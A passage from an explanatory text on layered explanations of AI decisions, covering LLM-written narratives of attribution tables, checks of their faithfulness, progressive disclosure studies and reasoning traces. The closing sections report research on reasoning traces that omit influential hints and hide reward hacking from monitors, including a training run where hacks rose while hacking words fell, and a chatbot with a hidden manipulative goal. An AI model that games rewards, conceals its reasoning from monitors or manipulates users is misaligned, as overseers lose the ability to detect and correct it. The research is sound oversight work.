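Designers increasingly ask a language model to turn the attribution table into a narrative, meaning ordinary prose that retells the explainer's output. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed an automatic way to check the result:

1. A language model receives the four factors with the largest attributions, the person's value and the average value for each, and the prediction. It writes about ten sentences and suggests why each factor might have counted.
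2. Another language model, the extractor, reads the narrative. For each factor, it records the rank (how important the narrative makes it), the sign (whether it pushed the output up or down) and the value, if the narrative gives a number.
3. A program compares these records with the table and calculates the share that match, separately for rank, sign and value.

For the loan, suppose the narrative is one sentence: "Missed payments, debts and low income led to refusal."

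| Factor | Rank in table | Rank in sentence | Effect in table | Effect in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | Raised risk | Raised risk |
| Debts | 2 | 2 | Raised risk | Raised risk |
| Income | 3 | 3 | Lowered risk | Raised risk |

Rank agreement is 100%, but sign agreement is two out of three, because the sentence reverses the effect of income. An applicant who believed the sentence might spend a year trying to earn more, even though their income already counted in their favour.

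The sentence has two other faults that the procedure would miss. It calls the applicant's income low, which is probably false, but the value check covers only numbers. It also leaves out the short time at the address, but the score covers only factors that the narrative mentions, so "Missed payments led to refusal" would get a perfect score. The procedure therefore tests whether what the narrative says agrees with the table, and the designer has to test completeness separately.

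To test the extractor, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the attributions among the factors and had a language model write 60 narratives from the shuffled tables. The extractor found a rank or sign error in all 60. They also ran it on 60 narratives that members of their team had written from correct tables. It flagged eight, seven of which contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording. The eighth was the only false alarm among the 53 correct narratives.

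These are good results, but shuffling usually puts several errors into a narrative, and the extractor had to find only one. A narrative with a single reversed sign, like the loan sentence, is harder to catch. Even with 60 successes out of 60, the extractor could still miss up to about one faulty narrative in 20.

### When the table contradicts common sense

The four language models in the 2024 study described 96% to 99% of signs correctly when given detailed instructions, about as well as the human writers, but only 77% to 92% when given brief ones. The detailed instructions required the models to make each factor's rank and direction clear, so a designer can prevent many errors by asking for both explicitly.

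The language models did much worse when the table looked wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs and the ranking before giving the table to the language models, so that it showed, for instance, that scoring goals had reduced a football team's chance of an award. Depending on the language model, between 15% and 31% of the signs in the narratives matched the original table instead of the reversed one, while ordinary mistakes would produce about 4%. In the student data, the language models most often restored the original sign for past failures, where the reversed effect was especially hard to justify. The researchers suspect that the language models restored the original signs to make the story plausible.

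In this experiment, the corrections happened to restore the truth. In real use, a strange row may accurately describe a strange model, like the child-welfare screeners' row about missing dates of birth. A language model that reversed such a row without flagging the change would remove evidence of the strange behavior from the layer most people read.

Another risk is that the narrative gives reasons that the table neither supports nor contradicts, such as that missed payments counted "because they suggest poor budgeting". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable claims by using a language model to measure how unexpected each one was. The method worked for 42 of 47 statements that they had made less reasonable by hand, but it was unreliable for narratives written from reversed tables, because those also gave plausible-sounding reasons. A bank can forbid reasons of this kind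 that the table can't support in the short layer.

### Agents that check and rewrite

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) builds the check into the writing process. Its system has up to four components, called agents. The narrator writes and revises the text. The evaluator extracts ranks, signs and values from it and lists the errors. The critic adds instructions, such as which effect to reverse, and the coherence agent gives instructions for smoother prose.

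They tried five combinations of these agents with five language models on 100 cases, 20 each from datasets on exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. All runs started with the same 100 narratives, which He and Martens had chosen as the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. About 30 contained errors. The table shows how many narratives the system still counted as unfaithful after two revisions.

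| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator and evaluator | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| With a language model as critic | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| With a critic that follows fixed rules | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| With a language model as critic, plus coherence agent | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 |
| With a rule-based critic, plus coherence agent | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |

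Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simplest design did best, reducing the number of unfaithful narratives from 30 to 6 and then to 3. He and Martens call this a 90% reduction after three rounds, counting the original narratives as the first round. The weaker language models needed the critic because the evaluator only identifies which factors have errors, without giving the correct version. The rule-based critic did about as well as the one that used a language model, and it costs less to run.

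The coherence agent mostly undid the improvement. It suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which changed their apparent ranking, and it sometimes suggested reversing an effect so the story made more sense. A designer who wants smoother prose should therefore rerun the faithfulness check after every stylistic edit.

With the rule-based critic, most of the language models stopped improving after two revisions. After nine revisions, 27 narratives across the five models still counted as unfaithful, but He and Martens judged that 23 of them were arguably correct. The evaluator had misread vague wording, such as a statement that one factor "slightly" improved the odds and another gave a "minor" boost. Phrases like "the second most important factor" avoided the problem and are also clearer for human readers.

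Longer narratives were harder to get right. After two revisions, rank accuracy was between 80% and 97% with eight factors, compared with 93% to 98% with four. This is another reason to keep the short layer to a few factors and leave the rest in a table, which needs no rewriting.

The final counts may be too favourable, because the same kind of evaluator guides the revisions and does the scoring. If it misses an error, the narrator gets no instruction to fix it and the narrative counts as faithful. He and Martens manually examined narratives that the evaluator had flagged, but relied on the 2024 validation for those it had passed. In a separate experiment, five evaluators from different language models voted on each extraction. This reduced the number of unfaithful narratives in the best result from three to one, but made some DeepSeek results worse, because the other four evaluators sometimes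 outvoted a correct one.

### Controlling the reading level

Rewriting a narrative for a particular reading level is also a stylistic edit, so it could introduce the same errors as the coherence agent. He and Martens leave adapting narratives to a reader's cognitive level for future work. In practice, a designer can set a target with a readability formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school year a reader needs, is a common one:

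grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The false loan sentence, "Missed payments, debts and low income led to refusal", has nine words and 13 syllables, so its reading grade is about 5. A corrected version, "Missed payments and debts led to refusal, despite good income", has ten words and 15 syllables, so its grade is about 6. A program that rewrote the text until it reached grade 5 would select the false sentence over the corrected one. Words such as "despite", "mainly" and "in your case" make a sentence longer, but they often add a qualification the sentence needs to be true.

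The formula also doesn't account for meaning. "Your debt ratio was high" scores as very easy, though many people won't know what a debt ratio is. The bank should use the score only to find sentences that need attention, have people from the intended audience read the result, and compare the final wording with the table again.

### Whether some groups get worse explanations

An average error rate can hide that some people receive much worse explanations than others. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested for such differences in explanations of unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Five language models wrote narratives for 100 people from each dataset, using the three factors with the largest attributions. The researchers gave the models details such as sex, age or race in some cases and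 withheld them in others, and sometimes changed one of these details while keeping everything else the same.

Sign accuracy ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 86% of the sign errors, as in the loan sentence, the narrative presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest language models did this with more than half of all favourable factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods because they sound reasonable but contradict the table. The extractor was fully correct on 94 of the 100 narratives they checked by hand, so its mistakes can't explain differences this large.

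These errors affected some groups more than others. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so for only 37% of women did the narrative give the most important factor the correct sign, compared with 70% of men. Hiding sex and age from the language model wouldn't solve this, because the error came from the years of experience. The two most accurate language models showed no significant group differences in faithfulness.

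The narratives differed by race in what they mentioned. In the law school data, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives for non-white applicants included a statement that gender and race had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. Narratives were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimer left less space for the explanation. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 15% of the less important factors when the language model was given their race and 28% when it wasn't.

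A bank therefore needs both an accurate language model and a prompt without protected details. It should also compare error rates between groups, including groups defined by ordinary facts such as years of experience. For a layer of one or two sentences, the bank may not need a language model. A program that fills in a fixed sentence, such as "[factor] raised your estimated risk", can't misstate the direction of a factor's effect unless it has a bug.

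### High scores that don't test the model

NEURON, a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, combines both approaches. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, used ordinary code to produce the lists of factors, values and effects, and a language model to combine them with medical knowledge and the patient's notes. Another language model then rated the narratives and a text version of SHAP's output on a scale from 0 to 1:

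| Quality | SHAP as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The narratives' higher average comes almost entirely from qualities other than faithfulness. No clinicians took part in the ratings. The scores are averages over 30 runs on the same patient data, so they show how much the text varied between attempts, not how well the system works for different patients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the language models still invented information despite strict instructions. In some runs, a smaller model's output described a patient as receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the patient was receiving neither.

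A judge that reads only the text and the list of factors can't tell whether the prediction model used those factors. The same problem affects explanations of image classifiers. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) acknowledges that its main scores measure semantic fit, and that a plausible description may not reflect the evidence the classifier used. A language model's explanation of its own answer is even harder to check, because there is no attribution table to compare it with.

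SHAP received a perfect 1.000 for completeness in the NEURON study, meaning that its attributions added up to the right total. SHAP's definition guarantees this, so the score confirms only that the software did the arithmetic correctly. Sarpong and Commey call the test trivial for methods of this kind.

An explanation can get perfect scores on both measures and still misdescribe the model, as the example with inputs X and Y shows. SHAP's attributions of 0 and 0.25 add up exactly to the difference between 0.75 and 1, so they would also get 1.000 for completeness. The sentence "Y raised the output" matches the table in rank and sign, so its wording would get a perfect score too. Yet in this case Y has no effect on the output once X is "yes", and the only way to find that out is to change Y and run the model again.

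## Linking the layers so that readers use them

Even a table that the bank has tested against its model helps only the applicants who open it, so the designer has to decide how readers move from one layer to the next. A link or button can open the detail. A stepwise design reveals a little more with each press, always in the same order. In a conversational design, the system answers the reader's follow-up questions.

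### A mood meter with and without detail

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) used the E-meter, a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is, to study how much detail people want. They trained its model, a weighted sum of 600 words, on 6,249 short diary entries whose writers had rated their own mood. Its estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so users were likely to see mistakes.

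One version of the page showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word as the person typed, green for positive and orange or red for negative. Both versions used the same model, so they were equally accurate.

For the first study, Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people online and dropped 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions. The remaining 74 watched animations of both versions and guessed how accurate each would be. They expected the word-level version to be slightly more accurate, giving it an average rating of 4.57, compared with 4.24 for the other version. They then used each version to write about an emotional experience.

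After that, 37 people preferred the version with coloured words and 37 preferred the gauge alone, and trust in the two versions did not differ significantly. Thirteen people who chose the gauge said the colours distracted them, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ. About nine people, or 24% of those who chose the gauge, preferred it because they thought it took the context of their writing into account, but it added up the same word weights as the other version.

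The gauge also hid errors. One person rejected the word-level version because it had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in their text, as unimportant. The gauge ignored that word too, but nobody could see that it had. People can therefore like a short layer partly because they misunderstand the model, and a preference survey would count this in the short layer's favour.

In the second study, 12 students used the meter and talked through what they saw. Six saw the coloured words while typing, and the other six saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The main analysis covers ten students, because two interviews had no audio recording. Some students found the full colouring excessive and wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. Four of the twelve thought the words and the gauge disagreed. One student wanted to press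 the button again, hoping for bullet points on why the meter worked as it did.

Springer and Whittaker built their proposal on that wish for a second press. The page would start with the gauge alone, and each press would add something:

1. A sentence explaining that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
2. The few words that counted most.
3. The other words that contributed.
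4. How the researchers collected the data, or a summary of the model.

Neither study tested this sequence. The students' comments are a good reason to try it, but they don't show that people would follow the steps or understand more. Springer and Whittaker also suggest that users may benefit if the first layer hides possible errors. That may suit a mood diary, but someone refused a loan may be reading the explanation to find errors.

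### Detail in steps or all at once

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested progressive disclosure in explanations of the data behind an AI system, including who collected it and what it covered. Their study of 32 participants compared short summaries with detailed versions, each with and without progressive disclosure.

The detailed explanations increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

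In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report that mental effort averaged only 3.5 out of 7 even for the detailed explanations, so progressive disclosure may have had little overload to relieve. With 32 people, the study could also have missed a modest reduction in effort. The result counts against the claim that presenting detail in steps reliably makes it easier to process, but a larger study with longer explanations might find some benefit.

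The higher ratings don't establish that people understood more. Anik and Bunt asked participants to list the system's strengths and weaknesses and judged the accuracy of their answers, but they consider this a limited measure of understanding. They also noticed that participants overlooked some parts of the detailed explanations. They warn that such readers may overestimate how well they understand the system, as in the illusion of explanatory depth.

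A project page on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, describes a more favourable result. According to the page, detail presented in steps takes about as much effort as a summary, and people prefer summaries. The published abstract contradicts both points, so designers should follow the abstract.

Other researchers have mostly asked people what they think of layered designs. *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender of scientific papers with basic, intermediate and advanced explanations. The team interviewed 14 students and researchers, who also thought aloud while using it, and found signs that choosing the level of detail helped with transparency, trust and satisfaction. Such interviews can show what users value, but not whether they understand more with three levels than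 with one.

For *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar (2025) showed prototypes for an AI diagnosis tool to eight doctors and eight medical students, and concluded that explanations should arrive gradually, in small pieces and in an order that suits the field. Muralidhar also identified a risk in giving patients very specific information about their ailments. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which patients with a speech impairment preferred less detailed explanations than their clinicians did. A hospital could therefore open the same explanation at different layers for patients and clinicians, as long as patients could still reach the detail.

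Companies have started to write rules for such designs. The business software company SAP defines three levels of explanation, plus a level 0 with none, in its guidelines *Explainable AI (XAI)*:

| Level | What the user sees | Example or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A label on the AI's output | "Ranked By: Price, Delivery Time, …" |
| 2 | The main reasons | At most three short sentences and, usually, three to five factors |
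| 3 | A full page on the reasons, data and performance | Mainly for experts, audits and high-risk cases |

Each level must make sense alone and add something new. In SAP's example of ranking suppliers, level 1 lists the criteria and level 2 adds that price has the biggest effect. For high-risk uses, designers can link level 1 directly to level 3. These rules are specific enough for a designer to follow, but they are advice and don't show that users understand more.

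SAP also advises against giving ordinary business users a link to level 3, saying they rarely need it. A buyer who doubts the reasons for a supplier's rank would then have to ask a colleague with access. Omitting the link keeps the interface simple, but most readers can't check the short layer against the full record.

### Follow-up questions and controls

People usually explain things to each other in conversation, and many researchers think AI systems should do the same. A refused applicant could then ask, "Would you have approved me with one fewer missed payment?" without working out which layer contains the answer.

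The system has to rerun the model to get that answer, because subtracting points in the attribution table could give a false one. Each reply is also new text, so the bank has to compare it with the calculated answer, even if ordinary code does the calculation and a language model only words the result.

Research on interactive explanations gives mixed results, according to a review in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026). Cheng and colleagues let people adjust the weights of factors in decisions on student applications. This improved measured and perceived understanding, but people took longer. Bove and colleagues tested an interactive display about insurance, which increased satisfaction without improving measured understanding. Kölmel and colleagues point out that interactive versions often give people more information than static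 ones. Some of the gains may therefore come from the extra information rather than the interaction.

In their own experiment, 64 non-experts were split into three groups that received equal information. Everyone saw counterfactuals for a classifier's decisions and could ask for new ones. The settings stayed fixed for one group, the system varied them at random for another, and the third group chose which inputs to favour or exclude.

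Measured understanding and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. The people who controlled the settings reported the most mental demand and frustration, while those with fixed settings felt they understood the most. More control can give lay readers extra work without improving their understanding. The experiment used controls rather than a chat, so it is only indirect evidence about conversational explanations.

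Readers also have to know what to ask. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a study of an AI tool for browsing content, 14 people had to start the conversation themselves. Eleven later said they would have preferred the AI to start, and one called the blank box intimidating. People contesting a refusal may have clearer questions than people browsing, but they may not know which facts a model uses.

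Some people do want to ask questions. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), eight of the 20 people invited to imagine better privacy information described formats for asking questions and exploring the details. A bank could serve both groups by offering ready-made questions, such as "What counted in my favour?" and "What data did you use?", above a box for other questions.

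### How often people open optional explanations

Few studies report how often people open an optional explanation of an AI system. Bahel and colleagues measured this in a program that teaches university students an algorithm. The program chose hints for each student and could explain each hint in up to six pages. Some students had to press a button to see the first page, while others saw it automatically beside the hint.

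| Design | Saw the first page | Opened further pages |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 7 of 16 (44%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| First page shown automatically | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Students who were shown the page automatically looked at it for about as long as those who had chosen to open it, around 12 seconds per hint, and most then continued beyond it. Bahel and colleagues also tried a message that asked students to stay when they tried to close the explanation too quickly. This worked less well, as seven of the ten students who saw the message closed the explanation anyway.

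Students who saw the first page automatically also improved by 70% of the possible amount between tests, compared with 20% for those with the button. The tests covered the algorithm they were studying, not how the AI chose its hints. More reading did not always mean more learning, since the two students with the button who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

The rates in the table don't apply to the general public. Bahel and colleagues chose students who scored low on enjoyment of mental effort and on conscientiousness, because an earlier study, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), had found that students who get less enjoyment from mental effort also engage less with explanations. That study used the same program with a broader group, who opened explanations for about three-quarters of their hints on average. This average covers 24 people, all of whom opened at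 least one explanation. Bahel and colleagues put the full group at 30, so the average for everyone may have been lower.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, redesigned an interface because people ignored its optional detail. The interface warns users when a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. In a pilot with 12 people, a panel beside the chat listed every manipulative tactic, but users found it overwhelming and rarely opened its entries. They did notice small tags under individual messages and opened their explanations. The final version therefore has one notice that everyone must see, tags that are always visible, and optional explanations.

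In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. On a scale from 0 to 100, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. Everyone in the group with warnings saw the notice, so the benefit may not have depended on the optional layers. Smith and colleagues tested all the parts together, so they can't say which ones worked.

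Readers may skip an explanation even when it is already on the screen. Most participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did not read every explanation in detail, and they spent about half as long on explanations when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Readers may therefore be least likely to examine an explanation when they and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

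Web searches offer a much larger but less direct comparison. In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a link within it in 1% of visits, according to a passage quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. This shows that readers can leave a link beneath a short text almost unused. However, these links lead to sources on other websites, not to an account of how the AI wrote the summary, and someone refused a loan has more reason to look further than someone running an ordinary search.

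A high opening rate does not necessarily mean that readers understand the explanations. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, found that how often people hovered or clicked did not correlate with their understanding. Both curious and confused people explored the explanations. A bank that counts clicks should also ask some of the readers who clicked what they were looking for and whether they found it.

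### What the short layer should say about the rest

Bahel and colleagues asked the nine students who never opened the explanations why not. Four saw no need, three hadn't noticed the button, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. A more visible button would help only the three who missed it. To persuade the four who saw no need, the link text has to name something they want to know. An applicant has more reason to click "See what counted in your favour and check the data we used" than "More details". Bahel and colleagues didn't compare wordings, so a bank would have to test several.

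The short layer should also correct the mistake readers are most likely to make about the model. The E-meter could have shown this sentence beside its gauge, "This score adds up individual words and ignores their context." Springer and Whittaker's proposal shows a similar sentence only after the first press, so people satisfied with the gauge might never see it. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* points out that such a note helps only readers who can understand and apply it.

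Vague wording can leave readers unsure what the AI did. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) examined labels on news articles written with the help of AI. Several readers found one-line labels ambiguous about the AI's role. A loan applicant told only "We used AI in this decision" would have the same doubt. A majority of readers in the study (22) preferred detailed labels, while 15 suggested a short label with more detail on request.

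The link also has to be honest about what it opens, so a bank shouldn't label a surrogate model "full explanation".

### Keeping the layers consistent

The gauge and the coloured words were consistent, although four students thought they disagreed. One word could outweigh many others. For example, if eight mildly positive (green) words were worth +2 each and one very negative (red) word were worth −20, the total would be −4. One of the students saw a slightly negative rating above a text with mostly green words, and eventually worked out that "upset" had pulled the rating down. Another assumed that the gauge compared the numbers of positive and negative words.

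The loan table could cause the same confusion. Suppose ten of the sixteen small inputs lower the applicant's estimated risk and six raise it. Income also lowers it, so eleven of the twenty rows lower the risk and nine raise it, yet the estimate is 14 points above average. An applicant who counts rows would think the bank had refused someone with a mostly favourable file. The bank can prevent this by sorting the rows by size, drawing a bar for each, and starting the layer with a sentence such as "Your missed payments and debts outweighed many smaller factors in your favour."

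A correct row can also look like a mistake. The E-meter gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which puzzled several students. Springer and Whittaker defend the weight because other research has linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. They consider leaving out features that would mislead users, but think such features would be hard to identify in advance.

Leaving out such a feature could hide a defect, as with the child-welfare screeners' row about missing dates of birth. It is safer to keep the row and add a note. If the designer can confirm from the training data why the model uses the feature, the note should give that reason. Otherwise, the designer should note only that the row is unusual and that the bank has checked that the model works this way.

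The sentence and the table can really contradict each other if they come from different runs of an explainer, different comparison groups, or model versions before and after an update. A bank can avoid this by saving one record of each decision, with the applicant's data, the model version, the comparison group and the attributions, and producing every layer from that record. SAP recommends adding timestamps in higher-risk uses, which would help an auditor find the right version.

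The layers should use the same words as well as the same numbers. If the sentence mentions "debts" and the table has a row called "DTI ratio", many applicants won't realise these are the same factor. SAP's rule against simply repeating the previous level is sensible, but each layer should repeat enough for readers to find their place. The table can start with the two factors from the sentence, in the same order, before adding income and the rest.

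Consistency between the layers matters because readers can catch a bad short layer only by noticing that it conflicts with the layer beneath. Encouragingly, a third of the students compared the two layers unprompted. Removing harmless mismatches makes real errors easier to notice. If harmless mismatches are common, readers will learn to ignore mismatches or will complain about the wrong things.

### If most readers stop at the short layer

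Even if few people open the deeper layers, those who do can catch errors that affect many others. Suppose 5% of applicants open the table, and one in five of them notices when the sentence gets the effect of income backwards, so 1% of all applicants notice the error. If a faulty template puts that error in 1,000 letters, about ten applicants will notice, and a single complaint could lead the bank to correct it for everyone. But if a language model makes the error in just one letter, the applicant has a 99% chance of missing it.

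The bank therefore can't rely on applicants to catch errors in individual letters, and has to check every sentence in a letter against its table before sending the letter. For errors that recur across letters, applicants need an easy way to report a mismatch, and someone at the bank has to look for patterns in the reports. The UK's two-tier public records also depend on a few expert readers to find problems for everyone else.

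The designer can also show some of the detail without making readers open it. An applicant has time to read a refusal and rarely receives one, so the bank could print the four main factors directly under the sentence. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, people were more satisfied when a brief structured explanation always appeared than when the system showed it adaptively. They still chose more slowly with the always-visible explanation than with none.

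A layer that is always open soon annoys someone who sees many decisions a day. Bahel's students looked at the automatic page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds each of the first three times it appeared, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on. Some found it distracting or confusing. Bahel and colleagues suggest showing the page automatically at first, then switching to a button once the student's attention drops. The child-welfare screeners, who have five to ten minutes per case, might benefit from the same design.

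The readers who open the deeper layers may also differ from those who would benefit most. In the earlier study with the same teaching program, adding explanations to the hints helped less conscientious students learn more but made more conscientious students learn less. If confident, well-educated applicants are the most likely to open the table and complain, the bank will hear mostly about errors that affect people like them. So it should also check a random sample of letters, including those to applicants who never opened the deeper layers.

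## Layering a language model's answer and reasoning

The loan model produces a single number, so the bank needs a separate program to fill in the table beneath its sentence. Many language models already produce something that looks like a deeper layer, because they write out their reasoning, sometimes at great length, before they answer. Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot, adds "I'm inclined to refuse this one" and asks for advice. The exchange then has four possible layers:

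| Layer | In the loan officer's case | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "I would refuse this application." | Every user |
| Reasoning summary | A paragraph about missed payments and debts | Users of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Reasoning trace | Several pages that work through the figures, try alternatives and correct mistakes | The provider's staff, and users of some models, such as DeepSeek R1 |
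| Internal activity | Long lists of numbers that the model computes for every word | The provider's staff, and anyone with the right tools if the model's parameters are public |

### What users can open

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the actual reasoning trace, only what seems to be a summary of it. Whether users can see the trace can change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025) said that users could read how Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached its answer. A company that builds a layered explanation on a visible trace may therefore lose that layer when it changes models.

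When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it explained why it would show users a summary of the model's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. It wanted its staff to be able to monitor a trace that training had not tidied up, but it did not want to show users such a trace. It also mentioned competitive advantage. A separate summary lets the provider give users a polite, readable account without altering the trace, but users who can't open the trace can't check the summary against it.

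In an example from Palod and colleagues, a sound summary of DeepSeek R1's reasoning left out the two parts that a reader with some calculus could have checked. The model had to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. It used a known trick to reduce this to the much simpler integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2. The trace contains a short proof of the trick and every step of the remaining calculation. The summary, which a different model wrote, only states the trick and gives the result of the "necessary calculations" as π²/4 − 2.

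A summary can also misreport the trace. A provider can check for this by comparing the two, much as a bank compares a narrative with its table, but the check can't show whether the trace itself is faithful.

### Why a longer layer can still be unfaithful

In the loan example, the bank makes the short layer by hiding rows of the table, so opening the table always brings the applicant closer to a complete account. A trace is different because the model writes it, just as it writes the answer. The model uses the trace when writing the answer, since it computes each new word from the text so far. But the trace may leave out things that affected the answer and include steps that made no difference.

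The loan officer's trace could therefore be incomplete or unsound. It would be incomplete if the officer's remark about refusing tipped the model towards refusal but the trace discussed only debts and missed payments. It would be unsound if it presented a page about the applicant's rent as decisive when the model would have given the same answer without that page. A longer trace can still have either fault, and several pages of careful arithmetic may make readers less likely to suspect one.

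Palod and colleagues go further and warn against treating a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. They cite experiments in which answers could be right even when the traces made no sense to people, and in which whether a trace was correct was only loosely related to whether the answer was.

### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

Anthropic researchers tested whether reasoning traces omit factors that influenced a model's answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and a complete trace would have mentioned the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those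 that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted shortcut that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in most tasks their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Training on hard problems that required more reasoning made traces more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

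These percentages don't measure how faithful traces are in general. The hints were deliberately odd, and a trace that omits one may still describe ordinary influences well. The scores also depend on how the tester decides whether a trace acknowledges a hint. For this reason, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left hint tests out of their comparison of faithfulness measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add that tests of this kind stop working as models improve, because they depend on tricking a model or catching it in a reasoning error. For example, a hint test can't measure the faithfulness of a model that ignores every hint.

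Another problem is that newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning outside the trace, the trace can become less complete even if everything in it is true.

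### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also make traces less faithful by trying to improve them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high training score without doing the task as intended. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

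The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by searching for hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

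Google compared this run with a similar one done after it had removed the reasoning from the penalty's input. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for a large run. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

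Anyone who wants to show traces to the public may be similarly tempted to train the model to make them presentable. A bank, for example, might train its model to write traces that sound fair and never mention an applicant's neighbourhood. The model could then still use the neighbourhood without writing about it. It is safer to put the polite wording in a separate summary and leave the trace alone.

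A model may also be able to keep something out of its trace without any such training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### Explanations that help predict the model

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's account of itself has some value, although the hint experiments and Google's run could suggest otherwise. They measured faithfulness with a prediction test that used language models in place of human readers.

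The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers count how often each guess was right.

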